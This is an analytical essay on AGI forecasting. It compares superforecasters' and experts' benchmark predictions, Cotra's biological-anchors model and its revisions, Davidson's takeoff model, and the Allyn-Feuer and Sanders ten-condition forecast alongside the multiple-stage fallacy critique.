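The history of AGI predictions is a poor reference class for a benchmark score, though. Past forecasts of other benchmarks are a better one, and those have tended to underestimate progress. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021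 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters set their forecasts for MATH much too low. Not all of this evidence existed in 2022, but one team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament noted that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones ahead of expectations. A forecaster who used that record as a base rate would have raised the forecast.

Many participants also doubted that trends would continue. Some argued that spending on computing power could not keep growing so fast, and others argued that growth that looks exponential may soon level off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. A common estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is about $60 million. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, though few people outside the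 company knew.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* before the 2025 contest had a median of November 2025, although their question required a model that the public could use. They had newer information and a shorter wait, and their error was months rather than years. But superforecasters and experts had the same cut-off date, so old information does not easily explain why one group did worse. It is also a better excuse for a late median than for a probability as low as 2.3%, because forecasters who know that their information will soon be out of date should spread their probabilities widely.

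Poor specification probably contributed little to the errors on the olympiad and the benchmarks, because those tests were clear. Specification matters more for the AGI date of 2060. As with Metaculus's questions, some teams argued for a later date partly because researchers might never bother to test one system on all four abilities, a reason unrelated to how capable AI will be.

The tournament's results cannot separate these causes, because superforecasters and experts differed in both their knowledge of AI and their use of base rates, and the organisers did not vary one while holding the other fixed. They could, for example, have given some teams a history of failed AGI predictions and others a table of past benchmark scores, then compared the forecasts.

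The questions due in 2030 may not settle much either. If Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 the institute began surveying LEAP, its panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It asks the panel new questions about once a month, and asks members of the public many of the same questions.

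The early results mostly repeat the 2022 pattern of forecasts that were too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

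The research group METR measures how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both year-end forecasts.

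People who expected fast progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for one programming benchmark and too low for a cybersecurity one, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. They also expected about half the revenue that the leading companies earned, and greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so the group's success may owe more to the short deadline than to its views about AGI.

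#### A solved problem and an unresolved question

In August and September 2025, LEAP also asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. Both groups gave about 20% for 2030.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he arrived at 2%, 40% and 80%. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since the prizes began in 2000, which suggests a rate of one every 25 years and about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030. Mayland rejected this rate because the problems were about a century old on average. Counting 100 years for each of the seven problems gives one solution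 in 700 problem-years. The six unsolved problems would add about 32 problem-years by the end of 2030, so the chance falls to between 4% and 5%. He ended up far above both figures, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

Mayland's forecast for 2027 relied on the Clay institute's rules, under which it recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anything published after 2025 would therefore be too late.

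On 20 November 2026, two months after AI apparently solved one Millennium problem, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified it the next day. The panel's 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve as "no", so Mayland's 2% should earn a nearly perfect score. Todd calls his own estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", which is true of the mathematics, but under Clay's rules it will probably turn out to have been a good forecast. The 2030 question could resolve either way, because the Clay institute has not decided how its rules apply to a proof found largely by AI.

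#### How the panel has changed its mind

The superforecasters on the panel no longer seem more cautious than the experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. They also expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

The experts' median AGI date of 2050 is conditional on a majority of panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For an even chance overall, 62.5% of the conditional forecast has to fall before the date (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median is 2047.

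The question is also about a vote by the panel, which may not match what is true of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* to be more careful about this distinction after readers objected that the text treated predictions of the panel's future opinion as probabilities of the event.

### The record of failed AGI predictions

Data on past predictions support the "long view" that some teams took in 2022. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts', and those that had already failed were much like those still open. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do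 any work a man can do.

If people predict AGI in "about twenty years" whatever the state of research, another such prediction is very weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 15 to 25 years, and an expert then predicts that it will. If a third of experts would make that prediction even when it was false, they can be at most three times as likely to make it when it is true. The prediction then raises the odds from 1:9 to at most 3:9, a probability of 25%. If experts would make it equally often in both cases, the estimate stays at 10%.

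This is a good argument for ignoring a bare date, but it doesn't show that AGI must be far away, as people often claim. The estimate would fall below 10% only if experts were more likely to predict AGI when it was not coming than when it was. A forecaster also can't count every failed prediction as a separate failure, because everyone who predicted AGI by 2000 was wrong for the same reason, and a prior like Davidson's already counts those years without AGI.

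The sample probably overrepresents the more hopeful part of the field, because someone who expects AGI in 300 years has little reason to publish a prediction about it. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers and also asked them about 32 narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT's release and judged that they had got the pace of progress about right overall.

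Many of today's short forecasts are also easier to judge than Simon's because they include milestones a few months or years away, and some of those dates have passed. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public and most experts were too pessimistic. He estimates that events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

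A sceptic can accept all this and still expect AGI to be decades away. Someone can forecast benchmark scores correctly and be wrong about how much the scores matter, and neither the tournament nor the 2025 survey found a correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term views. But the recent record makes it unreasonable to dismiss a short forecast just because Simon was wrong. A milder discount would multiply the forecast by Todd's factor of one to three, turning "AGI in two years" into two to six years. However, Todd's factor comes from claims about the next few months, and nobody has tested it on an event as large as AGI.

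## Ajeya Cotra's forecast from one precondition, affordable computing power

A base rate can't show how much work remains before AGI. A forecaster who wants to include that can work backwards from a precondition. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind. Its one precondition is that somebody can afford enough computation to train the AI. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) combines four quantities:

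- the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020
- the rate at which hardware gets cheaper
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed
- the largest budget anyone would spend on training one model.

Cotra used "transformative model" to mean roughly one that could raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs of the time used about 10²³ FLOP.

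### Six estimates from biology

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra took six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain does between birth and the age of 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds). She raised this estimate a thousandfold, mainly because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

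The largest anchor is all the computation done by animal nervous systems since neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, which does about 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the four anchors in between, she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. D is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of adjustable values in the network. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience each example takes. It is about one second for predicting the next word, but could be months if the model has to practise learning difficult skills from scratch. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

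A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her median for D as 22 trillion. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 2.2×10¹³, which is roughly 10³⁴. The genome anchor uses the same formula but assumes the network needs only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

| Anchor | Typical FLOP needed | Weight |
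|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She gave the lifetime anchor so little weight partly because nobody had yet built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If ten or a hundred times as much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company should already have paid for it and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's level and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

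### Turning computation into a date

Cotra assumed that in 2025 the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP. After that, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. That ceiling is generous, since Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the peak cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP and that of the Apollo programme at 0.8%. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, an improvement of about 30% a year.

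A simplified version, with a single target of 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how these assumptions produce a date. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4×10²⁶ FLOP, so the target is 25 million times too expensive. Each year, cheaper hardware multiplies what a developer can do by 1.32, bigger budgets by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.30. Together they give

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.30 ≈ 2.4

At that rate the gap would close in 19 years, in 2044. But spending reaches its ceiling of about $400 billion in 2042, which slows growth after that and moves the date to 2045.

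Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic improvement was the OpenAI image-recognition analysis that Davidson also used, which implies an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear test, whereas nobody can yet test progress towards a transformative model. If she had used 68% and changed nothing else, the yearly factor would have been 3.1 and the date 2040, five years earlier.

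Forecasts of spending can move the date even further. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran Cotra's model using superforecasters' median forecasts for some of its inputs, taken from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Their forecasts moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of spending.

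Cotra's full model replaces the single target with a probability distribution based on all the anchors. It put the chance that enough computation would be affordable at 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2030 to 15%, mainly because she was now forecasting a less capable AI. She had pictured one able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought an AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Such an AI might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible.

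She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation. Because of newer chips, bulk discounts and better use of each chip, a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In the simplified example, that correction alone brings the date forward by almost four years.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra discusses her underestimate and raises her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research without people by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

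### What held up and what did not

In his 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and steadily enough to measure. Her forecasts for hardware prices and spending were also close. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and Cotra had forecast $1 billion for that year. The superforecasters made their forecast two years after hers and were much further off, with $35 million for 2024.

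Cotra greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain rather than less than fourfold. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found most of the easy improvements on simple ones. The image-recognition task was simpler than training the most advanced models. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

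In the simplified example, a 200% improvement each year moves the date from 2045 to 2035. However, the spreadsheet behind the full model caps the total gain from algorithms at a thousandfold for this anchor. With that cap, the date can't come before 2041, however fast algorithms improve. A more accurate growth rate would have helped much less unless Cotra had also raised the cap.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, since he gives the same number for the actual growth of computation before adjusting for algorithms. Multiplying Cotra's inputs gives growth of about 2.4-fold a year, so the forecast underestimated growth by more than he reports.

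He also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. But the result barely changes only because the high and low anchors cancel out. With Cotra's growth rates, a target of 10³¹ gives 2036 and a target of 10³⁷ gives 2058. The choice matters less when growth is faster. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, the same targets give 2031 and 2039.

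A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure shaped the 2050 date, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replies that she had little opportunity to do this, because she knew of only one suitable study of algorithmic progress. The commenter points out that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast in several ways without changing that rate, so she could have adjusted other assumptions. This shows that reasonable choices could have produced quite different dates, though it doesn't show that anyone skewed the result.

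It is easier to show that the model's uncertainty is too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model uses single numbers for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. If Cotra had given each rate a range, the model would have assigned a probability of more than 8% to 2030.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 by letting AI speed up its own development. As AI takes over more tasks, it attracts more investment and does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI. His central estimate was that an AI able to do every economic task needs 10,000 times as much effective computation as one able to do 20% of them. If effective computation grew 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap would take ten years. With AI speeding up its own development, Davidson expected it to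 take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

Alexander's evidence on this model comes from John Crox, who updated it with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander reports that the new numbers move the date for AGI to 2030, as if better growth rates were enough. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) makes two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
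|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective computation grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| AI of 2024 can already do 2.5% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's average over several scenarios is 2030. The second change has the larger effect because it lowers the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³². But the 2.5% is a guess that Crox admits is hard to base on data. So most of the shift from 2040 comes from an informal judgment about how useful AI already was, something neither Cotra nor Davidson could have looked up.

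Alexander is impressed that the corrected model matches current opinion. Agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because that opinion could be wrong too, and the people who hold it have seen much of the same data.

### Too early or too late

Even if every input were right, transformative AI could arrive later than the forecast date, because affordable computing power may be necessary but not sufficient. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* notes that the model predicts when somebody could train such an AI. He guesses that building it and changing the economy with it could take up to four more years. Developers also need suitable data and training methods, and they must pay separately for enough hardware to run the AI after training.

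Cotra allowed for part of this problem. She gave a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little with 2020 methods, and she modeled those cases as having no transformative AI this century. But she did not model wars, regulation or other outside events that might stop a company from training an AI it could afford.

The forecast could instead be too late, because AI might need less computation than the brain comparisons imply. Crox puts the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective computation. Growth of 11- or 12-fold a year would bring those of late 2026 to roughly 10²⁹, a hundredth of the smallest requirement for a brain-sized network. AI at about that level was already solving famous problems in mathematics. The world economy was growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so the anchors could still be right about transformative AI, but they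 would have been a poor guide to when AI could surpass mathematicians.

Horizon length raises a similar doubt. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, with some later practice on longer tasks, and the models can now do hours of software work. An AI may therefore be able to do a day's work without training on many day-long examples, which the middle anchor assumes it needs.

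### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the method altogether. He saw no reason why an AI should need the same amount of computation as a brain or evolution used. A brain and an AI may use computation so differently that one total is a poor guide to the other. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, which a model of steady yearly improvement in algorithms can't represent. For example, nobody in 1900 could build an aeroplane at any price, but by 1920 many people could.

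Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, that the anchors are useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. The method gives a date both to someone who thinks AI needs about as much computation as a human lifetime and to someone who thinks it needs as much as evolution. In the simplified example, even evolution's 10⁴¹ becomes affordable in about 2075. Someone who considers AGI very unlikely this century then has to explain why that much computation would not be enough, or why nobody will be able to buy it.

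This is a good defence of the report's broad message, but it means giving up the median of 2050, the number most people quoted. The upper limit is also less certain than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the 10⁴¹ covers only the animals' nervous systems. To repeat evolution on a computer, a developer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in. Cotra thought this would probably take less computation than simulating the brains, but she was not confident.

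Yudkowsky argued for a date before 2050 without relying on anchors. Either existing methods would succeed quickly, or researchers would have decades to find better ones. Alexander thinks the first happened. As of 2026, he sees no new method that breaks the trends as Yudkowsky expected, although he agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. The argument supports an earlier date but doesn't specify a year, and a sceptic could answer that decades of research into better methods may also fail.

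## Ten preconditions multiplied: the forecast of under 1% by 2043

Cotra's forecast depends on one precondition, which developers could meet years before AI transforms anything. A forecaster can account for this by listing everything else that has to happen. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get 0.4%.

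Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

### A demanding definition

The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI". They set human cost at $25 an hour, which is more than about 90% of the world's workers earn. That amount has to cover computation, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They also require the AI to be at work on a large scale by 1 January 2043.

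Much progress would fall short of this. An AI as intelligent as a person could write best-selling books, publish well-cited papers and advise governments, but it wouldn't count if it needed enormous computers to run. Robots that can do most manual work wouldn't count either if they cost more than low-paid workers. The authors expect "stunning advancements" by 2043, and with the same method they put the probability of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%.

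### The ten conditions

Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour in computation | 16% | 3.8% |
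| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and build enough of them | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't delay AGI past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't cause such a delay | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
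| An economic depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the reduction comes from the first five conditions, which have a 1.1% chance of all being met. The other five lower that chance by about 60%.

The 60% for algorithms reflects how long engineers have struggled with tasks that simple animals manage. A nematode worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped every connection between them, but after a decade they still couldn't get a simulated worm to crawl or eat. Self-driving cars had repeatedly missed their promised dates. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

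The 40% for learning speed is based on how people acquire skills, which is by trial and error. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. If AI systems first became able to learn shortly before 2043, and could learn only at this pace, they would not be trained chemists or lawyers until about 2073. To have them trained by 2043, developers would need realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies of an AI that practise in parallel and pool what they learn.

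Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a robot body lasts 20,000 hours and can take up $10 of the $25 hourly budget, so it can cost up to $200,000. That price seems achievable to them, but they worry more about the number of robots, because doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new ones a year.

The 30% figure for war is the product of two guesses. The first is a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The second is a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline.

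### How they reached 16% for running costs

The authors' case for the lowest probability in the table starts with the human brain, which they think does between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's estimate. Part of the difference comes from an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. The rest comes from using the rate at which a neuron could fire, roughly 100 times a second, instead of its typical rate of once a second.

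In 2023 the best AI chip, Nvidia's H100, did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The authors assumed that a very large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would have taken 100,000 to a million of these chips, costing $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

AGI might need much less computation than a brain, or much more. The authors were so unsure that they divided the possibilities into ten bands, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less up to 10²⁵ or more, and gave each band 10%. For hardware, they gave a 50% chance that a dollar would buy about ten times as much computation as in 2023, 40% for a hundred times and 6% for a thousand times. Dividing the computation needed by what a dollar buys gives the hourly cost:

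| Operations needed per second | Hardware 10 times better (50%) | 100 times better (40%) | 1,000 times better (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | $2.50 or less | $0.25 or less | $0.03 or less |
| 10¹⁷ | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10¹⁸ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁹ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |

Each cell's probability is 10% times the figure at the top of its column. The cells below $25 add up to 14.8%, and two unlikely hardware outcomes not shown in the table bring the total to about 16%.

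Three cells come to exactly $25 and are counted as failures. If a chip cost $2.40 an hour instead of $2.50, all three would succeed and the 16% would become about 25%. The 16% is therefore rough, though this change would only raise the final answer from 0.4% to 0.6%.

The 46% for chips and electricity is an average over seven cases that the paper treats as equally likely. In the easiest, AGI needs fewer than 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. In the hardest, it needs more than a billion, along with more than 10,000 large power plants. The estimated chance of supplying enough of both falls from 98% in the easiest case to 34% at ten million wafers and below 1% in the two hardest.

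This average does not fully account for the condition on running costs. In most cases where AGI costs less than $25 an hour, it does so because it needs little computation. By the paper's figures, enough AGI to do a tenth of the world's work would then run on 300,000 to three million wafers, which the paper says the industry could probably make. The hardest cases come mainly from training, which could take up to a billion wafers. But an AGI that needs little computation to run will probably also need less to train, so the 46% looks too low even if everything before it is right.

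### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics quickly compared the paper with a famous forecasting failure. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, from the early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%.

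By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump then won enough delegates before the convention, so the sixth-stage fight never happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to explain what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes the explanation and disputes part of it. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that forecasters don't learn enough from the earlier successes they imagine. The probability of stage five should be the one you would give after watching Trump win stages one to four. Silver surely knew this rule, but it is hard to follow. If you consider a candidate hopeless, you can suppose he has won four stages and still picture the same hopeless candidate entering the fifth.

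Another mistake is to treat an optional stage, such as the convention fight, as a necessary one.

People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Ten stages at 80% each give an 11% chance overall, while ten at 98% give 82%. Readers who have learned that experts are overconfident may be especially reluctant to assign a stage 98%, even when that figure is justified.

Splitting an event into parts can change how likely it seems, even before anyone multiplies the probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in *Support Theory* (1994). People put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes each one easier to imagine.

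jefftk had run into this problem with an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. His first version had so many categories for "other" reasons it might fail that those alone came to 75%. He noticed and corrected it.

The same effect may have influenced the AGI forecast. In it, regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depression each have a 5% to 30% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, which sounds moderate. Together they have a 62% chance of delaying AGI that would otherwise have arrived by then. A person who was asked directly for the chance that at least one outside event would cause such a delay might well give a lower number.

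An appendix to the paper accidentally illustrates the problem. To argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it seems, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2/22, or 9%. They then admit that listing 20 futures with it and two without would have given 91%.

### When the steps share a cause

A simple example shows how much a forecaster can lose by not updating. Suppose ten steps have to succeed, and there are two kinds of world. In 30% of worlds AI progress is easy and each step has a 95% chance. In the other 70% it is hard and each step has a 50% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is

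0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A forecaster who considers each step separately would give it a 63.5% chance, the average over both kinds of world. Multiplying the ten chances together gives only 1%.

The 63.5% is correct for every step taken separately. The mistake is to keep using it after the first step, because each success makes it more likely that we live in an easy world:

| Step | Correct probability, if all earlier steps succeeded |
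|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 18%, as they should. But by the tenth step, the forecaster has to assign 95% to something that looked 63.5% likely at the start, which few people would be willing to do.

The same arithmetic applies to doubts about the forecaster's judgment. If you think Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are probably right, but give a 10% chance to a rival view on which each of their ten conditions is 95% likely, that rival view implies a 60% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Your overall estimate should then be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 0.4%, or a little over 6%, which is about 16 times the paper's answer. Adding a much more pessimistic view with the same weight would hardly change this, because a forecast of 0.4% can't fall much further.

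Early results would also change how much you trust each view. The chance of the first three conditions coming true is 86% under the rival view but only 3.8% under the paper's. If all three did come true, the probability that the rival view is right would rise from 10% to about 71%. You would then have to raise your estimates for robots and chips, even without new evidence about either.

The multiplication itself is still valid, because the chain rule is a theorem, and jefftk defends using it. Yudkowsky gave jefftk's cryonics estimate as his other example of the fallacy, but jefftk had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as noted in a footnote. He thinks that writing down the steps helps people avoid unrealistic plans. He also points out that businesses often use the method to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and that it works better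 for this than guessing the number directly.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is more trustworthy when each probability can be measured among cases that completed the earlier steps. A shop can measure how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay. There is no such data on how often countries with working AGI algorithms go on to build enough robots.

### The authors' defence

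Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism and discuss in a section of the paper whether their framework is a trick. They accept that multiplying ten uncertain numbers almost guarantees a small result. They cite Silver's forecast as an example of what can go wrong, but say they avoided his mistakes.

Their main defence is that their probabilities really are conditional. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and without that assumption their 46% would have been much lower. Some of their other adjustments lower the probabilities, because if AGI were close, governments would have more reason to regulate it, rival countries more reason to attack, and terrorists would find it easier to engineer a pandemic. So conditional probabilities don't always rise along the chain, although they do in the example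 of easy and hard worlds.

They also tried to describe the conditions broadly enough to cover many routes. The first condition doesn't specify a type of algorithm, and the fourth counts as met if AGI can be transformative without robots. The only firm technical assumption they acknowledge is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors. They put the chance of a replacement by 2043 below 1%, because major improvements to transistors have typically taken 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

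The forecast for 2100 is meant to show that the method can produce a high number. With more time, learning speed stops mattering, the probabilities for chips and power rise to 99%, and the product is 41%. This shows that the framework isn't rigged to give tiny answers, but it gives little evidence about whether the 2043 probabilities properly reflect how the preconditions are connected. Probabilities close to 100% multiply to a high number whether or not the forecaster has considered those connections.

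The paper invites readers to enter their own probabilities and correctly warns that it is difficult to get above 10%. Setting both algorithm conditions and all five possible delays to 100% still leaves 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46, or 4.4%. Even doubling each of the first five probabilities, capped at 100%, and removing the possible delays from regulation and AI gives only 14%. These results show that the forecast is robust if all ten conditions are necessary, and that the framework is too strict if they are not.

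### Which conditions are necessary

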